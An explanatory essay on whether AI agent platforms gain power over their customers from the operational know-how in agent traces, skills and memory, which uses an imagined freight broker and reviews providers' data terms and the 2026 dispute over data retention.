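# Do AI agent platforms gain power from knowing how their customers work?

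## The claim that hosting firms' work gives providers power over them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. For example, a chatbot can explain how to settle a disputed invoice, while an agent opens the accounting software, finds the invoice, compares it with the purchase order, writes to the supplier and records the outcome. Programmers were among the first to work this way. At Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described how their tools had progressed from completing a line of code to answering questions in a chat window, then to handling small assignments, and now to agents that take on an entire project (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026).

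Many firms rent their agents from an agent platform, a service where they build, run and store agents along with the agents' instructions, memory and connections to other software. Microsoft's Foundry is one. Javaid Sofi explains in an essay for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Foundry's customers choose among more than 11,000 models from suppliers including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the tools, billing and deployment stay tied to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Individual employees work more directly with Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Tunguz (2026), in *The Harness Is the New Battleground*, counts it as a "harness", the software through which a person works with the AI, and points out that even information about staff pay passes through such software. A provider is a company that runs a platform or the model behind it, and one firm's agents may depend on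 several providers.

As firms hand more of their daily work to agents, the platforms collect records of how that work goes. In 2026 several executives and writers argued that these records will give a few providers power over their customers, and in time over whole sectors.

The knowledge at risk is operational, meaning what a firm knows about how to do its own work. It includes the firm's procedures, the exceptions to them, the judgments its staff make and its standards of quality. Some of it is written in manuals, and some is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down and may be unable to state it. An agent needs a good deal of both to be useful. A firm can supply part of this knowledge as a skill, a stored package of instructions (sometimes with code) for a particular task. The agent may keep more as memory, information from past work that it uses in later work. Each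 run also leaves a trace, a record of the prompts, tool calls, outputs and human corrections. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the exposure lies more in process than in files, because a long session with an agent encodes a firm's sequencing, priorities and decision logic.

An imaginary freight broker finds lorries for companies with goods to move, and earns the difference between what the shipper pays and what the haulier charges. Its agents quote prices, book lorries and handle delays on a platform that also serves 100 of its rivals. One Friday, an agent books the cheapest haulier for a load of fish. A dispatcher cancels the booking and chooses a more expensive haulier, because the cheapest one has twice left a load standing over the weekend. She would never have thought to put that in a manual. The agent's trace records the booking, the cancellation and the replacement. After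 a year, the platform has thousands of other traces from this broker and its 100 rivals.

### Arrow's paradox, turned round

Economists have long regarded information as hard to sell. Kenneth Arrow gave the classic account in a 1962 paper on why free markets invest too little in research. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it, but after seeing it, Arrow wrote, "he has in effect acquired it without cost" (quoted in PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how*, 2026). An inventor with a better way of routing lorries would face this problem, because a demonstration good enough to convince a broker would also teach the broker the method. Arrow discussed patents as a partial remedy, since a patent lets the inventor disclose the idea and still charge for it.

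Nadella reversed the roles in "The Reverse Information Paradox", a post on X on 12 July 2026, arguing that the buyer is the one who gives something away. The better the results a firm wants from a model, the more it has to reveal of what it knows, so it pays "twice, once with money" and again with its own know-how. This knowledge leaks gradually through what he calls exhaust, which includes the prompts people write, the tools agents use and, above all, the corrections people make when the model is wrong. In his account, the imbalance grows because the seller keeps learning about the buyer, while the buyer finds out very little about what the seller has learned. Nadella also complained of a double standard in which model companies train on public data under fair use, but restrict customers from training their own models on the outputs and reserve the right to learn from how customers use the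 product.

The analogy with Arrow is loose. Arrow's buyer has the idea as soon as he sees it, so the sale may never happen, whereas Nadella's customer does buy and gets a working product. The seller gets a stream of text on its servers, and whether that becomes knowledge depends on what the seller keeps, what its contracts allow and whether anyone can extract a lesson from it. Nadella's reference to the economist Friedrich Hayek has a similar problem. He describes a firm's particular intelligence, in Hayek's sense, as knowledge that "no one else can hold", yet he worries that someone else soon will hold it. The two positions are consistent only if agents make that knowledge transferable, by getting people to spell out, correction by correction, what they previously just did. PPC Land notes that the post doesn't measure how much value passes to the seller this way and cites no empirical research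 on it.

At Davos, Nadella said that the sovereignty of the firm would become the year's most discussed topic, and that a firm unable to put its tacit knowledge into a model it controls is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere". He thought the location of the data centre mattered least. On 14 June he published a longer essay, which warned of "a few models that eat everything they see". Waters (2026), in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model*, reports that the essay's central comparison was with the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial towns while national output looked healthy. Nadella argued that a small number of systems could now absorb the knowledge of whole industries and sell it back to them as a service. He advised each company to own its "learning loop", meaning its data, workflows, record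 of which answers worked and private tests of quality. The company could then replace the general-purpose model underneath and keep what he called the "company veteran" expertise.

Microsoft sells much of what a company would need to follow this advice. Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in fiscal year 2025. Sofi sees the June essay as an instance of the old strategy of lowering the price of whatever customers buy alongside your own product. Microsoft once did this to PC makers by licensing its operating system to all of them and letting them undercut one another. If every company treats models as interchangeable, the model makers lose their pricing power and spending shifts to computing and tools. Sofi still thinks the advice is worth taking. Microsoft also has a financial interest in models, because it has its own and held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after that company's recapitalisation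 in October 2025, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. It also runs an agent platform, Foundry, so whatever is true of such platforms in general applies to Microsoft's too. Waters leaves open whether Nadella's remedy avoids the concentration of power or only moves it to another layer.

### Karp's charge and the feedback loop

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-software company Palantir, made a rougher version of the case in a CNBC interview on 1 July, eleven days before Nadella's July post. In the transcript, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026), he says that American companies are "livid", that they pay for tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) and get no value, and that the leading AI labs are stealing the "alpha" of their businesses. Investors use that word for returns above the market's, and Karp uses it for whatever makes a business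 better than its rivals. He says customers want to ask the labs whether they keep the data and "Are you going to enter our business?" He also asks why a lab that could make a customer a billion dollars would bill by the token when it could ask for 30 per cent of the gain.

Karp's evidence was the mood of Palantir's customers, many of whom, he said, do not want to speak in public. His two complaints are also in tension, because a model that does nothing useful for a freight broker is unlikely to replace one. Both could be right if the lab gains more from the broker's knowledge, which it can combine with what other brokers know, than the broker gains from the lab's output, but Karp did not say this explicitly.

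Karp admitted that he profits from the discontent. Palantir's product is a layer of software, which it calls an ontology, that defines a company's data and operations and sits between them and whichever model the company uses. Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data* (2026) reports that much of this software runs on customers' own premises, and that Palantir's shares rose about 9 per cent on the day of the interview. Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia also sell a complete "sovereign" AI data centre, from buying the hardware to deploying the applications. After the interview, Palantir published nine points on "AI sovereignty", which The Next Web's *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* describes as a sales pitch presented as a principle. The pitch seems to be helping sales. Palantir's revenue for the second quarter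 of 2026 was $1.9 billion, up 93 per cent from a year earlier, and CX Today (2026) reports that its chief revenue officer, Ryan Taylor, attributed its commercial growth partly to demand for sovereignty.

Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, reports that David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called Karp "exactly right" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic form a duopoly that leaves companies too little leverage. Nolan also notes that Karp's and Nadella's arguments both fit well with what their companies sell. This is a reason to check each step of the argument, but it doesn't show whether the steps are correct.

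In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, William Dinneen and Ben Vagle (2026) describe those steps as a feedback loop. A handful of labs serve millions of businesses. The labs currently say that they do not train on enterprise customers' data, but as their market power grows, they have strong incentives to change that commitment or get around it. Customers' information would make their models more capable. Better models would widen the gap with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, leaving customers with fewer alternatives. Eventually the labs would know enough about particular industries to compete with their own customers. In the freight case, the platform's model gets better at freight because brokers use it, and the brokers drop the weaker alternatives. As they come to depend on the platform, the provider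 gains still more of their knowledge, and it eventually offers to ship the fish itself.

Dinneen and Vagle make a forecast about incentives, whereas Karp alleges a theft already under way. If a lab kept all its present promises, that would refute Karp's claim but not their prediction. *Shadow Derivatives*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that vendors' standard contract terms already allocate the future value of what AI systems learn, in ways that copyright law would not permit if vendors presented the terms as claims of ownership.

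### Six premises

The full claim, from an agent's trace to power over a sector, needs all of the following.

1. **The platform holds operational knowledge in usable form.** The broker's skills, memory and traces sit on the provider's machines, in enough detail for someone to work out from them how the broker prices a load or picks a haulier.
2. **The provider can learn from it.** Training a model on the traces is one way. Studying how customers use the product is another: OpenAI's *AI in the Enterprise* describes learning from customers' use cases to speed up product improvements.
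3. **Knowledge pooled across firms beats what one firm knows.** Pooling means combining what a provider learns from many firms so that it can use the result beyond the firm it came from. What 101 brokers have taught their agents would have to be worth more, for the business of moving freight, than what the best of them knows alone.
4. **The advantage lasts.** Rival providers, and the brokers themselves, cannot cheaply learn the same things before the knowledge has paid off.
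5. **The provider can use it against customers.** It might open a brokerage, sell the brokers' methods to newcomers, or raise its fees for a broker that it knows cannot leave.
6. **The result amounts to concentrated power.** One or a few actors can then decide outcomes for many others who have no effective way to refuse, leave or resist.

Several of these can be false while others are true. A provider could store everything the broker's agents do and learn nothing from it if its contracts and technical design keep both its staff and its training runs from accessing the contents. Or the records could be too sparse to reconstruct a dispatcher's judgment, but the provider could still learn something about freight from usage metadata, such as which kinds of task fail and how often.

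The provider might also learn from each broker's work but gain little by pooling what it learns. Much of what a broker knows concerns its own shippers and hauliers, and what a rival knows about other shippers does not help with those. The provider could still harm this one broker. If it can see the broker's margins and how deeply the broker has built its agents into the platform, it can set its fees accordingly without knowing anything about the other 100. To take over freight broking as a whole, however, the provider would probably need pooled knowledge that is better than what the incumbents have.

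Even if the provider's knowledge is better, the advantage may not last, because prices on a route go out of date and a competing platform with 100 brokers of its own will learn much the same things. Or the advantage may last but be hard to use, because hauliers do not trust a newcomer, or because the provider's customers in other industries would take its entry into freight as a warning and leave.

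Even if the argument holds up to that point, the outcome might be ordinary competition. The provider opens a good brokerage and takes business from 101 brokers, but shippers still choose among several such services and can refuse and leave. A provider can also gain power without knowing how its customers work. If a broker can't afford to move its agents elsewhere, the provider can dictate terms without ever having read a trace. The lack of leverage that Sacks complains of may be partly due to this cost of switching. A ban on learning from customers' data wouldn't help a broker in that position. Making switching cheap and easy would, though the provider would keep whatever it had already learned.

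## What an agent platform can see of how a firm works

Before the freight broker's agent can book a lorry for a load of fish, somebody at the broker has to tell it how the firm books lorries. One way is to write a skill, using a format Anthropic published as an open standard in December 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing a plain-text file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a description of when to use the skill, followed by whatever instructions the writer chooses. The *Specification* recommends step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. The broker's skill might tell the agent to collect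 three quotes, reject any haulier without refrigerated trailers, and ask a person before paying more than £2,000.

An administrator then connects the agent to the broker's email, booking software and accounts, and decides what it may do in each. When the shipper's request arrives, the agent reads it, asks for quotes, picks the cheapest haulier and books. The platform records the run as a trace, which OpenAI's agent service does by default. According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, the record of each step can include the model's input and output, the tool the agent called, what it sent and what it got back. The trace of the fish load therefore contains the shipper's email, every haulier's quote and the booking. It also has a status for each step, but this shows only whether the step ran to completion, so a disastrous booking counts as completed just as a good one does.

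The trace may not include the dispatcher's correction. If she tells the agent to use the other firm, her message appears in the trace right after the mistake. If she instead makes a phone call and changes the booking in the broker's own software, the trace ends with a successful booking of the cheapest haulier, and anyone learning from it would wrongly conclude that the agent had chosen correctly.

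The load can leave more records later. The broker's developers might add it to an evaluation set, test cases with approved answers that they run each time they change the agent. The agent might save a note about the haulier in its memory. With enough cases, the broker could pay to train a model on them, which produces adapted weights, the model's internal numbers adjusted to the broker's work. Meanwhile, the platform counts tasks, tokens, minutes and failures.

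The table shows who at the broker can usually read each record, where it is stored unless the broker arranges otherwise, and what a rival broker would get from a copy.

| Record | Who at the broker can read it | Where it sits by default | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill files | Anyone with the folder | The broker's machines, and the provider's after upload | The official procedure and its known exceptions, ready to install |
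| Connections and permissions | Administrators | The platform's settings | Which software the broker uses, and what it lets an agent do alone |
| Traces | Staff with access to the project | The provider's servers, if the provider runs the agent | How each job went, with names and prices |
| Corrections | The same staff, if the correction went through the agent | Inside the trace, or in the broker's own software | Where experienced staff reject the obvious choice |
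| Evaluation sets | The developers who build them | The broker's files, or the platform if the tests run there | What the broker counts as a good job |
| Memory | Developers or ordinary staff, depending on the product | Usually the provider's servers | Current facts and standing rules, in short notes |
| Adapted model weights | Nobody, as text, but staff can put questions to the model | The provider's servers for a closed model, the broker's own for an open-weight one | Little from inspecting them, possibly a lot from using the model |
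| Usage metadata | Administrators | The provider's servers | How much work the broker has, of what kinds, and where its agents fail |

How much of this a provider holds depends on how the broker buys the model. A broker that runs its own agent software and only sends requests to a model can keep most of the records itself. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep the prompts and outputs of such requests by default, but that it requires 30-day retention for its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. For data kept under that requirement, Anthropic offers eligible customers access logs and encryption keys that they manage themselves. If the broker instead uses Claude Managed Agents, where Anthropic runs both the agent and the model, Anthropic keeps the transcripts until the broker deletes them. Anthropic also sells zero data retention, a commitment not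 to keep prompts and outputs after answering a request, but it does not cover managed agents or uploaded skills.

So the products that do the most for a customer also leave the most records on the provider's servers. Contracts govern what the provider may do with those records. Premise 1 also requires the records to be usable, which depends on how much of the firm's knowledge they contain.

### Know-how and local facts

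Even a complete trace might leave out most of what makes a broker good. The best-known reason comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright, which relates the curve of the path to the bicycle's lean and the square of its speed. Cyclists don't know this rule, and they couldn't use it to ride even if they did.

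Nobody has asked the dispatcher why she avoids the cheap haulier, but she would explain if they did, so her reason isn't tacit in this strict sense. Her feeling that a haulier on the phone is promising more than he can deliver might be tacit.

Polanyi's argument is a stronger objection to learning from manuals than to learning from traces. He thought that skills pass from person to person by example, and an apprentice who watches a master can pick up rules the master doesn't know he follows. Machine learning also works from examples, so a system can learn the dispatcher's rule without her stating it, if it has enough cases. Her one correction fits several rules: avoid this haulier, avoid it on Fridays, avoid it for chilled goods, or avoid the cheapest quote whenever a delay would be expensive. Fifty more corrections would probably show which one she follows, but they wouldn't help much if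 she chose the other haulier because she owed its owner a favour.

Friedrich Hayek, whom Nadella invoked, was writing about a different kind of knowledge. His 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" concerns "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and one of his examples is close to freight broking: a shipper who makes his living by using steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half full. This knowledge is easy enough to put into words, but it is scattered among many people and quickly goes out of date. Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those may be the differences that matter to the person on the spot.

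Part of Hayek's objection doesn't apply to traces. Each trace records the particular lorry, route, price and hour, and the agent is already working in the broker's business when a lorry comes free, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to report it. But a record of last Friday's empty lorry is nearly useless by Monday. More general information, such as which hauliers tend to have empty lorries on which days, stays useful, and it is closer to know-how than to Hayek's local facts.

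### Learning from records of good work

The best evidence that records can contain know-how comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 human support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which allowed a comparison between agents who had the assistant and those who did not yet. An outside AI firm had trained the assistant on the company's past chats, labeled with whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took and whether the company considered that agent a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use or ignore.

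With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the assistant's suggestions spread the habits of the best agents, who already had them. In a 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues called their evidence for this explanation "suggestive". It included a change in the weaker agents' messages, which came to read more like those of the stronger agents. Agents who had worked with the assistant also stayed faster during outages, when it gave them no suggestions, so they seem to have learned something from using it.

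The agents all worked for a single Fortune 500 company, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes in a summary of the study, and the chats came from that company too. This is good evidence that a vendor with one firm's records can pass the practices of that firm's good workers to its weaker ones. The study didn't test whether those practices would help another firm with different products and customers.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar split in a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. An AI assistant gave customer-service agents a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution. Customer ratings rose most for agents who had started in the bottom fifth, and fell for those in the top fifth. The best agents may have known things that the suggestions lacked, and done worse when they followed them. Or they may just have found the suggestions distracting.

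In those experiments, people took advice from software. An AI agent's equivalent of that advice is a skill file, and a model can't write a good one from its general knowledge. O'Reilly's *Agent skills work but the research shows most teams are building them* reports on a benchmark in which models wrote their own skills before attempting a task. Some did slightly better and some slightly worse, often because they failed to recognise what specialist knowledge the task required. A useful skill therefore contains something the provider's model lacks, and records of work are one place to find it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) covers systems that turn past runs, including failed ones, into lessons, workflows or code.

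In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI analysts read the records, or traces, of an agent's successful and failed runs and propose changes to a skill. The system then merged the proposals, keeping only what recurred across runs. In a test with questions about scanned documents such as invoices and letters, 50 examples were enough to produce a skill that raised one model's accuracy from 70 to 93 per cent. Skills built from one model's traces often helped other models, including some from other companies. Whoever has the traces can therefore extract a skill as a plain-text file and use it with a different model.

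*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gains on work closer to the broker's. Microsoft sponsored the study, which used 514 support tasks in areas such as car insurance and hotel booking. Without a skill, the agent passed 48.9 per cent of its runs. Skills from earlier runs raised that rate by up to 3.8 percentage points when the system writing them knew which runs had succeeded. When the researchers hid the outcomes, the best average gain was 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. On 480 tasks from investment banking, law and consulting, average gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 points.

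The hidden outcomes matter because a provider often can't see how its customers' runs turned out. Kang and colleagues point out that privacy and compliance rules can prevent anyone from inspecting or grading users' runs at scale, and a trace that ends in a completed booking doesn't show whether the fish arrived. The dispatcher's correction partly fills this gap, since it marks the agent's choice as wrong and supplies a better one. The support tasks in the study had simulated users and no experienced staff to overrule the agent, so the results may understate what someone could extract from the traces of a busy dispatch office, though it's hard to guess by how much.

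### Claude Tag and shared memory

A firm chooses what to put in a skill, and a dispatcher knows when she is correcting an agent. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched on 23 June 2026, can pick up knowledge without a skill or a correction. It puts Claude into a firm's channels on Slack, the workplace chat service, where anyone in a channel can give it work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), Claude builds up context as it follows a channel and, with permission, can learn from other channels and data sources. Anthropic says this gives Claude "the tacit knowledge necessary" for its best work. At first, Claude saw only one message at a time when deciding whether to join in unasked. Since August, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), it has used context from across the channel.

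The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has pointed out that shared agent memory of this kind absorbs know-how that nobody wrote down. If the broker's dispatchers complain in a channel that the cheap haulier has left another load standing, they inform the agent without meaning to. The know-how Claude Tag absorbs this way is mostly what people wrote to one another but never put into a document. It would not pick up a skill like that of Polanyi's cyclist, who can't put it into words.

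The notes that Claude saves are only a small part of what Anthropic holds. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* lists the contents of a session transcript: the messages Claude saw and who sent them, attached files, earlier versions of edited messages, whatever Claude retrieved from connected tools, and everything it said and did. Deleting a message in Slack doesn't remove it from the transcript. The transcript also includes messages from guests, so a haulier whom the broker invites into a channel adds its messages to the broker's record. Firms also have a reason to connect more of their systems. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* reports that the teams that get the most out of the product give it generous access from the start, because Claude can combine information from different systems.

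The memory consists of short notes, such as a decision made in the channel or a rule that somebody asked Claude to remember. Under the current rules in Anthropic's documentation, anyone in a channel can ask Claude what it remembers there, correct it or tell it to forget. Notes from a private channel stay in that channel, but Claude can save notes from a public one for use across the workspace. The firm's Owners, its most senior administrators on the service, can view, edit and delete the memory files.

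Getting the records out is harder. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle* states that a customer's data exports don't include Claude Tag's transcripts or memory. Customers on the Enterprise plan can read the transcripts through a separate compliance interface, and an Owner could presumably copy the memory files by hand. Memory and transcripts stay until somebody deletes them, though Enterprise customers can set transcripts to expire after 30 or more days of inactivity. These restrictions come from the product and aren't inherent in agent memory. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how developers on its managed service can read, edit and export each memory directly.

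Customers can also find it hard to reconstruct what an agent did. At launch, Anthropic said that administrators could view a log of everything Claude had done and who had asked for it. Anthropic now states in its documentation that there is no per-action log of every task and who asked for it, and directs administrators to the transcripts and the connected services' own logs. This matters less for a single job, because each result links to the full record, including tool calls, which anyone in the channel can open (Anthropic, *How Claude Tag works*).

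Employees lose control of this knowledge before their employer does. In *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, Crimmins, a privacy manager at the games company SEGA of America, argues that agents come to record how professionals order their questions, escalate doubts and interpret ambiguous rules, and that the record stays behind when the professional leaves. Crimmins worries about the effect on people's careers. The broker benefits, because if its best dispatcher resigns, her successor can ask the agent which hauliers to avoid. But the agent's notes are on the provider's servers, and they make the agent harder to give up.

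### What stays out of the record

A haulier may agree to collect the fish at six on a Friday evening because the dispatcher once found him a load when he was short of work. The trace records only that he agreed. A rival who learned the reason still couldn't use it, because the haulier owes the favour to the dispatcher.

Most physical work also stays off the platform. A warehouse worker who stacks crates so that cold air can get between them leaves no record unless somebody describes or photographs the stack. The same is true of phone calls and office conversations, although a broker that lets agents make its calls and transcribe its meetings will bring many of those conversations onto the platform.

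Unstated reasons are a harder gap to notice, because the record can look complete without them. The broker's owner might carry a load at a loss to keep a shipper's business through a bad winter, and the trace would show the price but not his reason. A system that learned from it could mistake the price for a normal one. Or he might decline to quote because he suspects the shipper is about to go bankrupt, and then there may be no trace.

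These gaps are wider in some trades than in others. An insurer's claims department receives, discusses and settles much of its work in text, so an agent platform could hold nearly everything about a case. The freight broker's platform has the broker's quotes, bookings and complaints. Someone could probably use those to reproduce the broker's routine pricing and list of bad hauliers, but would still have trouble getting a lorry on a Friday night.

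## What providers may learn from customers, and what they can learn anyway

The provider is well placed to be that someone, though its contract limits what it may do with the broker's records. Even a provider that keeps to the contract can learn how freight broking works in other ways, some of which don't require the broker to be a customer.

### The business terms

In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI makes two promises about customer content, meaning the inputs a business sends and the outputs it receives. OpenAI will use this content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and it will not use the content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Training a model on the broker's traces would break both promises. So would having a product manager read the traces for ideas about a freight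 service, even if no model were trained on them.

A newer version has since replaced that text. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, dates the agreement in force to 1 January 2026, and under the passages it quotes, the customer still owns the outputs. A week later, OpenAI (2026) repeated on its privacy page that it doesn't train on business data by default, and added that a custom model is for the customer's use alone.

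Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms bar it from training models on customer content. The company went further in September 2026, writing in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". This statement is from an announcement and isn't a contract term, but it would be awkward to take back.

Google Cloud's terms in 2025 required a customer's permission or instruction before Google could train a model on the customer's data. Microsoft made a similar promise for the models it hosts on Azure, and added that it doesn't pass customers' prompts to OpenAI. But its data protection addendum from the same period let Microsoft compile statistics about customers' data for purposes including product strategy, without analysing the content.

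So the default at all four companies is no training. A customer can change that default, sometimes without noticing.

The simplest way for a provider to get permission to learn from a customer's data is through a setting the customer turns on. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that turns on Development Partner Mode lets Anthropic use whatever the customer submits, including to train models. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* points customers to a similar setting in the dashboard for its API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls the model. In 2025 OpenAI gave some developers free daily usage for turning it on, so the person who makes the choice may be a developer trying to save money. The broker's traces also contain hauliers' quotes and shippers' emails, and the people who wrote those have not agreed to let the provider use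 them.

Providers can also learn from feedback, though this is less obvious. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI may exploit a customer's feedback "without restriction or compensation". This clause probably doesn't cover the dispatcher's correction about the fish, because she typed it to the agent as an instruction, which makes it an ordinary input. A complaint to OpenAI's support staff that the agent keeps choosing unreliable hauliers looks more like feedback. The thumbs-down button falls somewhere in between. According to Anthropic's 2025 privacy documentation, when a user pressed it in Claude, Anthropic stored the whole conversation and could train on it. The button collects conversations in which somebody thought the model was wrong, and Nadella singled out corrections as the most revealing part of a firm's exhaust.

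A customer that shares a custom assistant can also give the provider rights to its contents. OpenAI lets users package instructions and files as a "GPT", a customised version of ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), anyone who shares a GPT with others grants OpenAI an irrevocable licence to use, copy, modify and distribute all of it, and these terms prevail over the main agreement if the two conflict. The licence makes sense for a GPT in a public store, which OpenAI has to copy in order to show it to anyone, but the wording doesn't distinguish between sharing with the public and sharing with a colleague. It is unclear whether "use" would include training models. Either way, a broker that put its list of bad hauliers into a shared GPT would have a weaker case for objecting if OpenAI used the list than one that kept it in a prompt.

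OpenAI's first promise is hardest to reconcile with a clause on its enterprise privacy page, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Automated Content Classification of Business Data*, that reserves the right to run any business data through automated classifiers, "including to better understand how our services are used". OpenAI regards the resulting labels as metadata that contain none of the business data. The label on the fish trace might be "freight, rebooking, human override", which reveals no name or price. But the classifier has to read the trace to produce the label, and a strict reader of the agreement could object that studying how people use a product isn't necessary for providing it to this customer. OpenAI seems to hold that it promised to protect the content but may use general facts about it, and most of what a provider can learn without breaking its promises depends on that distinction.

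When a customer leaves, OpenAI has to delete the customer's content within 30 days, unless the law requires otherwise or the customer has agreed to something else. This duty doesn't clearly cover labels and usage statistics.

OpenAI's terms bar customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its own, even though customers own those outputs. OpenAI makes exceptions for in-house classifiers and for models that customers fine-tune on its service. Anthropic's terms contain a similar ban, and this is the double standard Nadella complained about. The ban would affect the broker mainly when it switched providers, because the traces it would want to use to train a replacement model are full of outputs. A model that only books lorries might not count as a competitor to OpenAI, but a general office agent might.

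### The retention dispute of 2026

A provider can keep data for years without training on it, or train on data it deletes the same week. The terms above mainly cover training, but the big argument of 2026 was about keeping customer data.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 and started keeping the prompts and outputs of both models for at least 30 days. This changed nothing for most customers because, according to Anthropic, the rule affected only organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic's terms let it designate a model as a "Covered Model" and retain data from that model despite any promise of zero retention. Customers who objected could keep zero retention by staying with older models.

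Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could come from an honest researcher, but together they look like preparation for a break-in, and a system that discards each conversation straight away can't connect them. Anthropic also mentioned criminals who steal a business customer's credentials, whom it can catch only by noticing unusual activity on the account. In a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

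CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt the new models. According to Anthropic's later summary, their objections had little to do with training. A firm that hires another company to store its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many of these firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety, and an Anthropic employee reviewing a flagged conversation would not be authorised to see them.

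On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system looks for patterns across related conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems scan them, and if they find something, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can share the content to appeal. OpenAI already made one exception to zero retention, keeping images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because it has a legal duty to report them.

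The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that Anthropic had been working on much the same thing with more than 100 customers, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, under their own keys and access rules, and Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. The alerts go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, has to find people to deal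 with the alerts.

OpenAI's system has shipped. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, dates the start of the rollout to 22 September, and by late November OpenAI's documentation listed Private Safety Processing among the options. Anthropic's system was further behind. In late November its *Covered Models* still described a phased rollout, with 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could have ordinary zero retention in the meantime, though Anthropic may modify or withdraw that arrangement. CX Today's headline that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement was therefore premature.

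OpenAI also reserves the right, with notice, to stop offering a particular customer zero retention on a given model. In one version of this, it stores the content encrypted and rules out human review unless the law requires it. In another, meant for investigating severe risks, it may keep flagged content and have people read it.

These systems help most when a firm runs its own agent software. OpenAI's hosted agent service isn't eligible for zero retention, and it keeps an agent's stored state until the customer deletes it. On Azure, according to an answer on the Microsoft Learn support forum, agents, threads and traces may store data even when the customer has zero retention for the model. The freight broker, which rents the whole agent, would still have its traces on another company's servers.

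Firms that can keep their own records are partly protected if, as Dinneen and Vagle forecast, labs eventually break their promises about training. A lab that breaks its promise in 2029 can't train on records from 2027 if they are in the customer's storage and encrypted with the customer's keys. It could still start learning from new requests, since the model has to process each one to answer it.

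### Learning without training on customer content

Providers are most open about claiming usage metadata for themselves. OpenAI defines "system data" as account details, analytics, usage statistics, billing records and similar information that contains no customer content. From this data, OpenAI would learn that freight agents are busiest on Friday afternoons and that many of their runs fail at customs forms. That is enough to suggest building a tool for customs forms, but not to learn how to fill them in.

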